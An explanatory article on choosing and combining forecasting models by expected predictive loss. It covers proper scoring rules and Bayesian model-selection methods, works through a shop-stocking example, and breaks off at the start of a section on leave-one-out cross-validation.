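# Choosing and combining forecasting models by expected predictive loss

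## Forecasts, losses and posterior predictive distributions

A forecasting model uses past observations to predict future ones. Forecasters can often fit several models to the same data, and the models will usually disagree. Bayesian decision theory treats a forecast as an action and judges it by a loss function, which measures how bad the forecast is for a given outcome. Because forecasters don't know the outcome in advance, they average the loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They then choose the forecast that minimizes this average, called the expected predictive loss.

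A forecaster can use expected predictive loss to find the best forecast from a single model, rank rival models, choose one of them, or set the weights for combining them. Each use requires a probability distribution for the outcome and a loss function.

### From past data to a predictive distribution

Suppose a shop must decide how many units of a product to stock for next week. Sales over the past four weeks averaged 100 units a week.

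A model is a family of probability distributions for the data. The shopkeeper assumes that weekly sales are independent and normally distributed around a long-run mean, with a standard deviation of 10. The long-run mean, θ, is the model's unknown parameter. Her prior is her probability distribution for θ before she sees the data; a flat prior favours no value. The likelihood is the probability of the sales she saw, calculated for each value of θ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the posterior, her distribution for θ after seeing the data. Here it is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10/√4 = 5.

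The posterior concerns the long-run mean, but the shop has to meet the demand of one particular week. To get from one to the other, she averages the model's distribution for a new week over all values of θ, weighting each value by its posterior probability. With D for the data and ỹ for next week's sales,

$$p(\tilde y \mid D) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. A computer can approximate it without solving the integral by drawing a value of θ from the posterior, drawing a week's sales from the model with that θ, and repeating both steps a few thousand times. The simulated weeks follow the predictive distribution.

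The posterior predictive distribution is wider than the model's noise distribution. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, splits the predictive variance into the noise variance, averaged over the posterior, and the variance from uncertainty about the mean. For the shop, that is 100 + 25 = 125, a standard deviation of 11.2. A plug-in forecast treats the best estimate of θ, 100, as certain, so it includes only the noise variance and has a standard deviation of 10.

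The plug-in forecast and the predictive distribution differ little in the middle and more in the tails. The plug-in forecast puts 95 per cent of its probability between 80.4 and 119.6, while the predictive distribution puts only 92 per cent there. The chance of sales above 130 is about 1 in 740 under the plug-in forecast and about 1 in 270 under the predictive distribution. More data narrows the gap. The predictive standard deviation would be 14.1 after a single week and 10.05 after a hundred.

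Averaging over θ accounts only for uncertainty about the parameter. If sales are drifting upwards, or the true standard deviation is 20, the model is wrong and averaging does not correct the forecast. Clarke and Yao (2023) argue in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* that predictors must be tested against outcomes, because a posterior can concentrate on a distribution that did not generate the data.

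The word "ensemble" has two meanings in forecasting. Meteorologists use it for many runs of one weather model from slightly different starting conditions, while statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it for a set of forecasts from different models. The distinction matters because an error built into one model affects all of its runs, whereas different models may err in different directions. Clarke and Yao revisit Francis Galton's contest, in which 787 men made valid guesses at the weight of an ox, and treat each man as a forecaster with his own model and prior. The men's guesses therefore form an ensemble of different models, whereas 787 guesses by one man would form an ensemble of runs. Without a qualifier, the word is best kept for ensembles of different models.

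### The best forecast depends on the loss

Write a for an action and L(a, ỹ) for the loss it causes when ỹ happens. The rule, as Vehtari and Ojanen (2012) set it out in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, is to choose

$$\hat a = \arg\min_a \int L(a, \tilde y)\, p(\tilde y \mid D)\, d\tilde y .$$

Vehtari and Ojanen maximise expected utility, which is equivalent to minimising expected loss if utility is defined as negative loss. The predictive distribution used to compute the expectation must come from a model that the forecaster believes. They also call this model the reference model when it is used to judge simpler candidates. The manual of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, gives a more general version in which the probabilities of the outcomes can depend on the decision. A shop would need that version if full shelves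 attracted customers. In the example, demand does not depend on the order, so the same predictive distribution applies to every possible order.

Under squared error, L = (a − ỹ)², the expected loss equals the predictive variance plus the squared distance between a and the predictive mean. The variance does not depend on a, so the best forecast is the mean. For the shop, the mean is 100 and its expected loss is 125.

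The median of the predictive distribution minimizes expected absolute error, L = |a − ỹ|. Raising the forecast slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below. The two effects cancel when half the probability lies on each side. The shop's predictive distribution is symmetric, so its median is also 100.

Suppose that each unit short costs the shop 3, in lost profit and annoyed customers, and each unit left over costs 1. Consider adding one more unit to an order of a. If F(a) is the predictive probability that sales stay at or below a, the extra unit saves 3 with probability 1 − F(a) and wastes 1 with probability F(a). Adding units lowers the expected cost until 3(1 − F(a)) = F(a), which gives F(a) = 3/4. The best order is therefore the 75 per cent quantile of the predictive distribution. In general, the best order is the quantile whose level equals the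 unit cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the two unit costs.

For a normal distribution, the 75 per cent quantile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the predictive distribution gives an order of about 107.5 and the plug-in forecast gives 106.7. Under the predictive distribution, the expected costs of these orders are 14.21 and 14.25, while ordering the mean, 100, has an expected cost of 17.84. In this example, the asymmetry of the costs matters far more than the uncertainty about θ. However, the plug-in forecast underestimates the expected cost of its own order, giving 12.7 instead of about 14.2, which matters if the user is deciding whether to sell the product at all.

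Comparisons of forecasters can be badly misleading when nobody specifies the loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price with a heavily skewed distribution. A statistician who knew the true distribution issued its mean each day, while a pessimist always issued 0.05, regardless of the data. The statistician won easily on squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist was slightly ahead on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. On error relative to the forecast, an optimist who always issued 5 beat them both. The statistician did poorly on absolute error because she reported the mean, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster who had the same knowledge but was told in advance that absolute error would be used issued the median and scored 0.86.

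A single number is sometimes an inadequate forecast. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) shows simulated data that fall into separate clusters, so the mean lies where outcomes hardly ever occur. Even without such clusters, a single number is inadequate when several people with different costs will use the forecast, because each needs a different quantile. In both cases the solution is to forecast the whole distribution, which requires a way to score distributions.

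### Scoring a whole distribution

Let the action be a probability distribution, and let a(ỹ) be its density, or probability per unit of sales, at the value ỹ. The log score is log a(ỹ), the logarithm of the density at the outcome. Higher scores are better, so the negative of the score is a loss. Vehtari and Ojanen show that the expected log score is highest when the forecaster reports the full posterior predictive distribution.

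Any other report q falls short of the best by an amount called the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(\tilde y)\, \log \frac{p(\tilde y)}{q(\tilde y)}\, d\tilde y ,$$

which is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: swapping p and q generally changes its value. For the shop, with the predictive distribution as p and the plug-in forecast as q, it comes to 0.013.

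Clarke and Yao reach the same conclusion by decomposing the loss. If the model is right for some value of θ, the divergence from that true distribution to the forecast q, averaged over the posterior, is the sum of two terms. The first is the expected information about θ in the next observation, which does not depend on q. The second is the divergence from the posterior predictive distribution to q, which is zero only when the two are equal. In the shop's case, the first term is 0.112, which comes from having seen only four weeks of data. The plug-in forecast adds 0.013, for a total of 0.125.

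The log score belongs to the class of proper scoring rules. Write S(P, Q) for the expected loss of a forecaster who reports P when the outcome follows Q. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put the definition in terms of rewards, with the inequality the other way round. Either way, a forecaster who believes Q has no reason to report anything else.

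Two more proper rules recur throughout the literature on forecasts. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability. For a quantity such as sales, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\, dx ,$$

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than x, and the indicator is 1 if the outcome did turn out no greater than x and 0 if not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, read it as the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every x. They also give an equivalent form, the average distance between the outcome and a draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. That version is convenient when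 the forecast exists only as a pile of simulated values. The CRPS is a loss in the units of the quantity itself, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error. If the shop sells 110 units, a bare forecast of 100 has a CRPS of 10, and the predictive distribution has a CRPS of 6.0.

Improper rules can look just as sensible. The shopkeeper believes that sales have a 25 per cent probability of exceeding 107.5. Under the Brier score, her expected loss is 0.1875 if she reports 0.25 and 0.25 if she reports zero. If the loss is instead the absolute error |p − y|, her expected loss is 0.375 if she reports 0.25 and 0.25 if she reports zero, so she does best by reporting zero even though she believes the event is possible.

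The linear score, which rewards the forecaster with the density at the outcome rather than its logarithm, has the same defect. Suppose the shopkeeper believes sales follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 11.2 but reports a narrower one with the same centre. Her expected score rises as the reported distribution narrows, and in the limit of a spike at 100 it is 41 per cent higher than if she had reported her actual belief. Under the log score, her expected loss for the same spike would be unlimited, because sales will almost certainly miss it.

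Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show this in a simulation. They generated 10,000 product lifetimes, each the sum of three independent random stages lasting three, two and one months on average. The first forecaster knew the combined length of the first two stages and gave the correct distribution for the third. The second had the same information but assumed half the true average length for the third stage, so its forecasts were too early and too narrow. The first forecaster scored better than the second on the CRPS (0.495 against 0.576) and the negative log score (0.992 against 1.290), but worse on the linear score, written as a loss (−0.502 against −0.670).

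Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Squared error applied to the mean of a forecast distribution is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts with the same mean get the same score. Lindgren fitted models to 20 simulated observations whose noise varied along the horizontal axis, then tested them on 2,000 new ones. A model that wrongly assumed constant noise did only 6 per cent worse on squared error than the model of the correct form, 7.39 against 6.99. On the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which for normal forecasts is the negative log score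 up to scale and a constant, the constant-noise model scored 4.82 and the correct one 1.51.

### Why two proper scores can disagree

Under a proper loss, the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. But in practice none of the candidates is the true distribution, and different proper losses can rank them differently.

Suppose the shop's long-run mean really is 100, so that its sales follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 10. Two forecasters get the mean right, but one reports half the true standard deviation and the other reports double. The table gives their expected losses and the expected cost to a shop that orders by each forecast, first when a unit short costs 3 times as much as a unit left over, then when it costs 99 times as much.

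| Forecast | Negative log score | CRPS | Cost, shortage 3 : leftover 1 | Cost, shortage 99 : leftover 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True spread, 10 | 3.72 | 5.64 | 12.7 | 26.7 |
| Half the spread, 5 | 4.53 | 6.10 | 13.5 | 72.1 |
| Double the spread, 20 | 4.04 | 6.56 | 15.1 | 46.5 |

The forecast that is too wide has the better expected log score, while the one that is too narrow has the better expected CRPS. These expectations are exact, so more data would not make the two scores agree. Neither score is wrong, because the better forecast depends on the user's costs. A shop with costs of 3 to 1 does better with the narrow forecast, but a shop where a shortage would do serious harm, perhaps a pharmacy, should use the wide one.

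The asymmetric penalties in the table are typical. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that a broad class of proper losses, including the log score and the CRPS, penalizes overestimating a feature of a distribution differently from underestimating it.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain why the choice of score can matter. Suppose a user takes precautions against a yes-or-no event whenever its forecast probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on what the precautions cost and what they prevent. Every proper score for such events is a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts much more weight on thresholds near zero and one, where users guard against very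 rare or nearly certain events. If one forecaster has the lower loss at some thresholds and a second forecaster at others, their ranking depends on the weights. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, in a chart called a Murphy diagram. A forecaster whose curve is lower at every threshold scores better under every proper score.

How often that happens is less clear. The econometrician Andrew Patton named three circumstances in which scores may disagree: the forecast comes from a misspecified model, meaning that no parameter values make the model match the process behind the data; the forecast contains estimation error; or each forecaster knows something the other does not. Almost every real comparison involves at least one of these. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) derives conditions under which one highly imperfect forecast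 still beats another on every score, but only for forecasts of a mean.

The CRPS and the negative log score disagree in this way in the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, who do not dwell on it. One forecaster knew only the first stage of each product's life but drew the correct conclusions from it. Another knew the first two stages but forecast a third stage that was three times too long on average. The first forecaster did better on the CRPS (0.949 against 1.001), while the second did much better on the negative log score (1.429 against 1.858). Both differences are statistically significant.

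On real data, too, the ranking of models can depend on the score. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) found this when it compared regression models on 101 datasets under a range of proper scores. It also cites an earlier study, by Merkle and Steyvers, in which the Brier and log-score rankings of the same forecasters had a correlation of only 0.15. Some of the changes in ranking in *ScoringBench* probably mean little, because the two leading models on the CRPS had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, and the differences among the leaders were negligible in size.

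Waghmare and Ziegel see no way to avoid this dependence and advise choosing the score to suit the application. They add that for any distribution there is another with a different tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to its own. A good average score therefore would not show that the pharmacy's probabilities of extreme outcomes are accurate.

When a single decision depends on the forecast, a suitable score is easy to build. Clarke and Yao find the action that would be best if the forecast were true, then score the forecast by the loss from that action once the outcome is known. This score is always proper, because no other action has a smaller expected loss under the true distribution than the one derived from it. For the shop, the score is the cost of ordering the forecast's 75 per cent quantile. It is not strictly proper, since two forecasts with the same 75 per cent quantile get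 the same score even if they differ elsewhere, but those differences don't matter to a shop that only ever places this one order.

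## Choosing one model by the loss it is expected to cause

A forecaster who can keep only one of several models has to choose before she knows the outcome, so she compares them by expected loss. Calculating expected loss requires a probability distribution over the outcome. Each model gives a different one, so she must first decide which distribution to use for the comparison.

### Two decisions in a row

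José Bernardo and Adrian Smith gave the standard Bayesian answer in a 1994 textbook, and Vehtari and Ojanen build their survey on it. The forecaster makes two decisions in a row: she picks a model from a list, and then she picks a forecast with that model's help. To compare the models she works backwards. For each candidate $M_j$ she finds the forecast that would be best if $M_j$ were right,

$$\hat a_j = \arg\min_a \int L(a, \tilde y)\, p(\tilde y \mid D, M_j)\, d\tilde y ,$$

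and then she averages the loss of that forecast over the distribution she actually believes, which comes from the reference model $M_*$. She chooses the model with the smallest result:

$$\hat M = \arg\min_j \int L(\hat a_j, \tilde y)\, p(\tilde y \mid D, M_*)\, d\tilde y .$$

The candidate model's distribution determines the forecast, and the reference model's distribution determines that forecast's expected loss. Using each candidate's own distribution for both would make overconfident models look best, such as the shop's plug-in model, which underestimated the cost of its own order. Vehtari and Ojanen give the extreme case of a model that puts all its probability on a single value. Its expected loss under its own distribution is zero, so this method would select it.

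Under squared error, the familiar split into a variance and a squared distance gives each candidate an expected loss of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y \mid D, M_*) + \big(E[\tilde y \mid D, M_*] - E[\tilde y \mid D, M_j]\big)^2 .$$

Under squared error, the reference model's predictive variance adds the same amount to every candidate's expected loss, so the best candidate is the one whose mean is closest to the reference model's mean. Under the log score, the best candidate is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model's predictive distribution to its own.

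A single model can produce different forecasts. Zeng (2025) compares misspecified models by Kullback-Leibler loss and considers three forecast distributions for each: the plug-in distribution, the posterior predictive distribution, and a predictive distribution based on the "sandwich" posterior. The sandwich posterior replaces the usual posterior's spread with an estimate of sampling variation that stays accurate when the model is misspecified. Zeng shows that in large samples the sandwich version has a lower expected loss than the standard posterior predictive distribution.

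### Reasons for choosing a smaller model

If the reference model is one of the candidates, it has the lowest expected loss under any strictly proper score, because its predictive distribution is the one the forecaster believes. Vehtari and Ojanen conclude that a forecaster who has a rich model and has found no serious fault in it does not need to select a model and should forecast with the one she has.

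The reason for choosing a smaller model has to be something other than its forecasting loss. The model may need fewer measurements in future, run faster or be easier to explain to its users. The forecaster can account for these differences by adding a term $c(M_j)$ to the expected loss of each model. Vehtari and Ojanen cite a health policy study that did this by putting a monetary value on both the collection of patient data and the accuracy of the mortality predictions.

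More often, forecasters leave the cost unstated and take the simplest model whose expected loss is close enough to the reference model's. This is workable, but the threshold for "close enough" then replaces an explicit cost, and two forecasters with the same beliefs can reasonably choose different models.

Kowal (2021), in *Bayesian subset selection and variable importance for interpretable prediction and classification*, treats selecting variables as a decision that needs a loss function. A prior that favours models with few variables cannot replace the loss function, because a prior describes beliefs about how the data arise. A forecaster may believe that most variables matter a little and still want a formula that uses only three of them.

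### What the forecaster can compute

The integral over the reference model's distribution assumes that a reference model exists. Bernardo and Smith distinguished three situations.

In the M-closed case, one of the candidates is the process that generated the data, but the forecaster does not know which. She gives each candidate a prior probability, updates it with the data, and mixes the candidates' predictive distributions, weighted by the updated probabilities. This mixture is her reference model, and she can compute the expected loss of every candidate under it. In practice, the true process is rarely among the candidates. Vehtari and Ojanen give the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidates generated the data. They add that the mixture has often predicted well even outside the M-closed case, so acting as if the case were M-closed is often not too unreasonable.

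In the M-complete case, none of the candidates is the true process, but the forecaster can write down a richer model that expresses her beliefs. For example, a shopkeeper might trust a large model that includes weather, holidays and competitors' prices, and want a rule simple enough for a new employee to apply. She can compute the expected loss of each simple rule by averaging over the large model's predictions, but she has no meaningful probability that any one rule is true. A mixture of the candidates may still serve as the reference model if it is rich enough to describe her beliefs.

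The M-open case arises when she cannot write down any model she would trust to describe future sales, for instance because a large competitor has just opened next door. She then has no distribution to average over, so she uses past observations in place of future ones, usually through cross-validation, which scores each observation with a model fitted to the others. This gives an estimate of expected loss with sampling error, whereas in the other two cases she can calculate the expected loss exactly under a reference model. If that model is wrong, the calculated losses are wrong too, and more computation does not help.

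### The most probable model

In the M-closed case, a simple rule is to keep the candidate with the highest posterior probability. This rule minimizes expected loss when the loss is zero for naming the true model and one for naming any other, because the expected loss of naming $M_j$ is then one minus its posterior probability. This loss does not depend on how far apart the models' forecasts are or on the size of the forecast errors.

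Suppose models A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and predict 10, 20 and 21. The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 16.25. The table leaves out the noise within each model, which adds the same amount to every expected squared error.

| Forecast from | Probability | Forecast | Expected loss for a wrong name | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 10 | 0.60 | 65.25 |
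| Model B | 0.35 | 20 | 0.65 | 40.25 |
| Model C | 0.25 | 21 | 0.75 | 48.75 |
| Average of the three | | 16.25 | | 26.19 |

Model A is the best choice for naming the true model but the worst for forecasting under squared error. B and C give nearly the same forecasts and together hold 60 per cent of the probability, though neither is as probable as A. If B and C keep their relative shares, A's probability has to rise above 0.52 before A becomes the best single choice for forecasting.

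In the table, using B alone gives an expected squared error 14.06 higher than using the average, so dropping the other two models is worthwhile only if the cost of running them outweighs that increase.

A different loss can change the best choice again. Suppose the noise is small and a forecast is useful only if it is within two units of the outcome. A forecast of 20 then succeeds with probability 0.60 and a forecast of 10 with probability 0.40, while a forecast of 16.25 almost never succeeds.

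With only two models, the more probable one is always the best choice under squared error, because the average lies nearer to its forecast. With three or more, posterior probabilities alone do not determine the best model. *Optimal Predictive Model Selection* (Barbieri and Berger, 2004) shows this geometrically by plotting each model as a point. The average lies somewhere inside the shape the points enclose, and the best single model is the one whose point is nearest to the average. That model need not have a high probability. In one of the paper's configurations, with two possible variables and three models, the best model has posterior probability zero. Likewise, a fourth model in the table that predicted 16 would be the best single choice even if the data had ruled it out as the truth.

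### The median probability model

Barbieri and Berger looked for a rule that would identify the best single model from probabilities alone. They studied linear regression, where the candidate models differ in which variables they include, and assumed that some outside constraint forces the forecaster to use one model repeatedly for future cases. They set out to find conditions under which the most probable model forecasts best, but all the results they could prove were about a different model.

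A variable's posterior inclusion probability, $p_i$, is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the models that contain it. The median probability model consists of the variables for which $p_i$ is at least one half.

The reason for the threshold of one half is easiest to see when the variables are uncorrelated. Suppose that variable $i$ has the same estimated coefficient, $\tilde\beta_i$, in every model that includes it. In the average of all the models its coefficient is $p_i \tilde\beta_i$, because the models without it contribute zero. A single model must use either $\tilde\beta_i$ or zero. Write $l_i = 1$ if the model includes the variable and $l_i = 0$ if not, and let $q_i$ be the average squared value of the variable in future cases. The model's expected squared error exceeds that of the average by

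$$R(M) = \sum_i q_i\, \tilde\beta_i^2\, (l_i - p_i)^2 .$$

Each variable contributes its own term, so the forecaster can decide on each one separately. Including variable $i$ leaves a gap proportional to $(1 - p_i)^2$, and omitting it leaves one proportional to $p_i^2$, so inclusion is better whenever $p_i$ exceeds one half.

The proof requires that the variables be uncorrelated in future cases, that the coefficients not change from model to model, and that the list of candidates contain the model the rule picks. A list of all possible subsets meets the last condition, as does a list whose models include an interaction only alongside its main effects. Barbieri and Berger also prove the result for correlated variables when the models form a nested sequence, such as polynomials of increasing degree, provided that future cases resemble past ones and every model's estimates are the same multiple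 of the least-squares estimates. The forecaster then adds up the models' probabilities, starting with the smallest model, and picks the model at which the total reaches one half. If A, B and C formed such a sequence, the total would be 0.40 after A and 0.75 after B, so the rule would pick B, which is also the best of the three in the table.

The median probability model can have a low probability. Barbieri and Berger analysed a chemical experiment with three possible effects and four candidate models: the full model, with a probability of 0.134, and three models that each omit one effect, with probabilities of 0.456, 0.286 and 0.124. Each effect is missing from only one candidate, so all three inclusion probabilities exceed one half and the full model is the median probability model. Its excess loss was 9.41, compared with 10.03 for the most probable model. Barbieri and Berger do not recommend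 the prior that produced these figures, but the arithmetic would be the same for any prior that gave similar probabilities.

They also tested the rule when the true process was not among the candidate models. They simulated noisy observations of the function −log(1 − x), which no polynomial matches exactly, and fitted polynomials of increasing degree under three different priors. With 30 observations, the median probability model had an average loss of 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the prior, compared with 0.88 to 0.99 for the most probable model and 0.81 to 0.85 for the average of all the models. With 2,000 noisier observations, the advantage over the most probable model was 0.01 or zero. The better forecasts also came from larger models. In one setting with 100 observations, the median probability model averaged 43 terms and the most probable model 23. This matters to anyone who wants a single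 model to save resources, since the loss in this experiment does not include a penalty for extra terms.

The conditions often fail in practice, and the evidence is weaker when they do. Barbieri and Berger computed the expected loss of all 16 possible models on a textbook data set with 13 observations and four correlated variables. The most probable model, with variables 1 and 2, had a probability of 0.275 and an excess loss of 8.19. The median probability model also included variable 4 and had an excess loss of 0.18, the lowest of the 16. They say the example is typical of their experience, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the result holds generally.

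They also describe a case in which the rule fails badly. Three variables are nearly identical, each predicts the outcome very well, and the candidates are the three one-variable models and a model with no variables. Given the data, the empty model has almost no probability and the other three share the rest equally, so each variable has an inclusion probability of about one third. The rule therefore omits all three variables and selects the empty model, which forecasts far worse than any of the others. When variables are strongly correlated, a forecaster can avoid the problem by computing the expected loss of the leading candidates directly.

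### The Gelfand and Ghosh criterion

All of these methods need a reference model or a set of posterior probabilities. In 1998 Alan Gelfand and Sujit Ghosh proposed a criterion that needs neither, because it compares each model's predictions with the observed data.

Imagine repeating the study under the same conditions. For the model under examination, let $z_i$ be the new value of observation $i$, with predictive mean $\mu_i$ and predictive variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $y_i$ be the value that the forecaster actually saw. She chooses a number $a_i$ that should be close to both, with a weight $k \ge 0$ on closeness to the observed value. Under squared error her expected loss is

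$$E\big[(z_i - a_i)^2\big] + k\,(y_i - a_i)^2 = \sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - a_i)^2 + k\,(y_i - a_i)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $a_i = (\mu_i + k y_i)/(k+1)$, a weighted average of the prediction and the observation. At that point $\mu_i - a_i = k(\mu_i - y_i)/(k+1)$ and $y_i - a_i = (y_i - \mu_i)/(k+1)$. Substituting both and adding over all the observations gives

$$D_k = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{k}{k+1} \sum_i (y_i - \mu_i)^2 .$$

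The second sum is the squared misfit, which tends to fall as a model becomes more flexible. The first sum usually rises, because each parameter is more uncertain when the model has more of them. The forecaster picks the model with the smallest total.

Suppose the shop's four weeks of sales were 92, 108, 96 and 104. The constant-mean model has a predictive variance of 125 for each week, 500 in all, and a squared misfit of 160. A model with a straight-line trend, the same known noise and flat priors has a total predictive variance of 600 and a squared misfit of 131.2. With k = 1 the criterion is 580 for the constant mean and 665.6 for the trend, so the shopkeeper keeps the constant mean. In this setting each extra parameter adds 100, the noise variance, to the total predictive variance. It lowers the criterion only if it reduces the squared misfit by more than 100(k + 1)/k. This threshold is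 200 when k = 1 and falls towards 100 as k grows, so smaller values of k favour models with fewer parameters.

There is no agreed value for k. An earlier criterion by Joseph Ibrahim and Purushottam Laud corresponds to letting k grow without limit. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2001), in *Criterion-Based Methods for Bayesian Model Assessment*, argue that this choice has no theoretical justification and derive better ranges of k for linear models. They used k = 1 in their experiments.

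The main objection to the criterion is that it uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Fitting moves the predictions $\mu_i$ towards the observations $y_i, so the misfit understates the errors the model will make on new data. Vehtari and Ojanen report that statisticians have turned away from methods that reuse the data in this way. The variance term partly corrects for the reuse, as the shop example shows, but that example takes the noise as known. If the modeller estimates the noise from the residuals, an overfitted model can have both a small misfit and a small variance. For example, a cubic curve passes exactly through any four weeks of sales, so if the noise were estimated by the average squared residual, both sums would be zero and the curve would beat every other model. A sensible prior on the noise reduces the problem, but the variance term still depends on each model's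 own estimate of its uncertainty.

Vehtari and Ojanen also point out that the optimal $a_i$ lies partway between the prediction and the observed value, which is not available for a new case. A forecaster who selects a model by this criterion and then forecasts with its predictive mean is therefore using a different action from the one used to compute the criterion.

One defense of the criterion draws on *Model choice*, a 1999 paper that states the goal as good prediction of a replicate, "tempered by fidelity to the observed values". On this reading, the misfit term is a second aim and was never meant to estimate future error. The defense is consistent, but it implies that $D_k$ does not estimate expected predictive loss.

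Ibrahim and colleagues respond with a calibration. In a trial of the drug AZT with 183 patients, their criterion was 16.30 for a model with four variables and 16.82 for a model with only the patient's count of CD4 immune cells, but the scores alone do not show whether a difference of 0.52 is large. They therefore simulate data sets from the best-scoring model and compute the difference between the two models' scores in each. The distribution of these differences shows how large a gap to expect. They simulate from the model's prior rather than its posterior to avoid using the data twice. The method requires a proper prior, and it helps to interpret the gap but does not change which model scores best.

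Dey, Delampady and Gopalaswamy (2018), in *Bayesian Model Selection for a Class of Spatially-Explicit Capture Recapture Models*, tested 25 variants of Bayesian selection methods on 120 simulated wildlife surveys, in which detectors record animals and a model estimates how many there are. When the data carried little information, they recommended the posterior predictive loss approach for identifying the true model. For identifying the model and estimating the population together, they generally preferred Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models. The study gives limited support for the posterior predictive loss criterion, because the true model was always the most complex of the four candidates, which favours any method that tends to choose large models. The test also counted how often a method identified the true model, which is again the zero-one loss and provides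 little evidence about forecasts.

### Projecting the reference model onto a smaller one

A forecaster who has a reference model and wants a smaller one can make better use of what she already has. In the two-decision scheme, each candidate is fitted to the data separately and produces its own forecast. Projection changes the second decision. The forecaster sets the smaller model's parameters so that its forecasts come as close as possible to those of the reference model. With the log score, she chooses

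$$\hat\theta_j = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde y \mid D, M_*) \,\|\, p(\tilde y \mid \theta, M_j)\big).$$

Suppose the loss is squared error and the smaller model is a linear formula in a few variables. Let $\hat y_i$ be the reference model's mean prediction for case $i$. The expected loss depends on the coefficients only through the squared distance between the formula's value and $\hat y_i$, so the best coefficients come from an ordinary least-squares fit to the predictions $\hat y_i$ instead of the observed outcomes. Kowal calls this a "fit to the fit". The reference model does not have to be linear.

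Suppose the shop's reference model predicts sales from the temperature and the number of passers-by. Both variables are standardised to mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.5, and their coefficients are 6 and 4. The shopkeeper finds counting passers-by tedious and would like to stop. If she deletes that variable and leaves the temperature coefficient at 6, the mean squared difference between the new forecasts and the reference model's is 16. Projection raises the temperature coefficient to 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, because more people pass by on warm days, and reduces the difference to 12. If the reference model's predictive variance is 125, her expected squared error rises from 125 to 137, and she can decide whether that increase is acceptable.

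She could instead fit the temperature-only model directly to past sales. That fit would estimate the same coefficient of 8, but it would be more affected by noise in the sales figures, much of which the reference model's predictions have already smoothed out. With projection, she also doesn't have to choose a prior for every small model, which Vehtari and Ojanen consider a major difference from the usual approach. To carry the uncertainty about the parameters over to the small model, she can project each posterior draw of the reference model's parameters.

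The method depends on having a good reference model. Vehtari and Ojanen note that if the reference model has overfitted the data, the selection will favour overfitted small models too. Trying more candidates adds no further overfitting, because the forecaster compares them with the reference model's predictions rather than with the noisy data.

Even a good reference model may not single out one small model. Kowal applied projection to a large data set on educational outcomes with strongly correlated variables, and found more than 200 subsets of variables that predicted new cases almost as accurately as the best one. Small changes in such data can change which subset ranks first, so he recommends reporting all the near-best subsets and identifying the smallest one and the variables they all share. A forecaster who needs one model can then choose among them by how much their variables cost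 to collect.

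## Estimating expected loss from data already seen

In the M-open case the forecaster has no reference model, so she has to estimate expected loss from the outcomes she already has. If she scores a model on the data she used to fit it, the model looks better than it is. This was the main objection to the Gelfand and Ghosh criterion.

At the best-fitting parameter values, the total log score of the shop's four weeks of sales is −13.69 for the constant mean and −13.54 for the straight-line trend. The trend would have scored at least as well as the constant mean whatever the sales had been, because a constant mean is a trend whose slope is zero, and the best-fitting slope never fits worse than a slope of zero.

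### Expected log predictive density and leave-one-out

Most Bayesian software estimates the expected log predictive density, or elpd, which is the total log score a model can expect on a new data set of the same size. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as

$$\mathrm{elpd} = \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y_i \sim p_t}\big[\log p(\tilde y_i \mid D)\big] ,$$

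where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over new outcomes drawn from $p_t$, the distribution that really generates the data. Nobody knows $p_t$. Leave-one-out cross-validation replaces the average over $p_t$ with the outcome that actually occurred, and it forecasts each outcome from all the others:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}),$$

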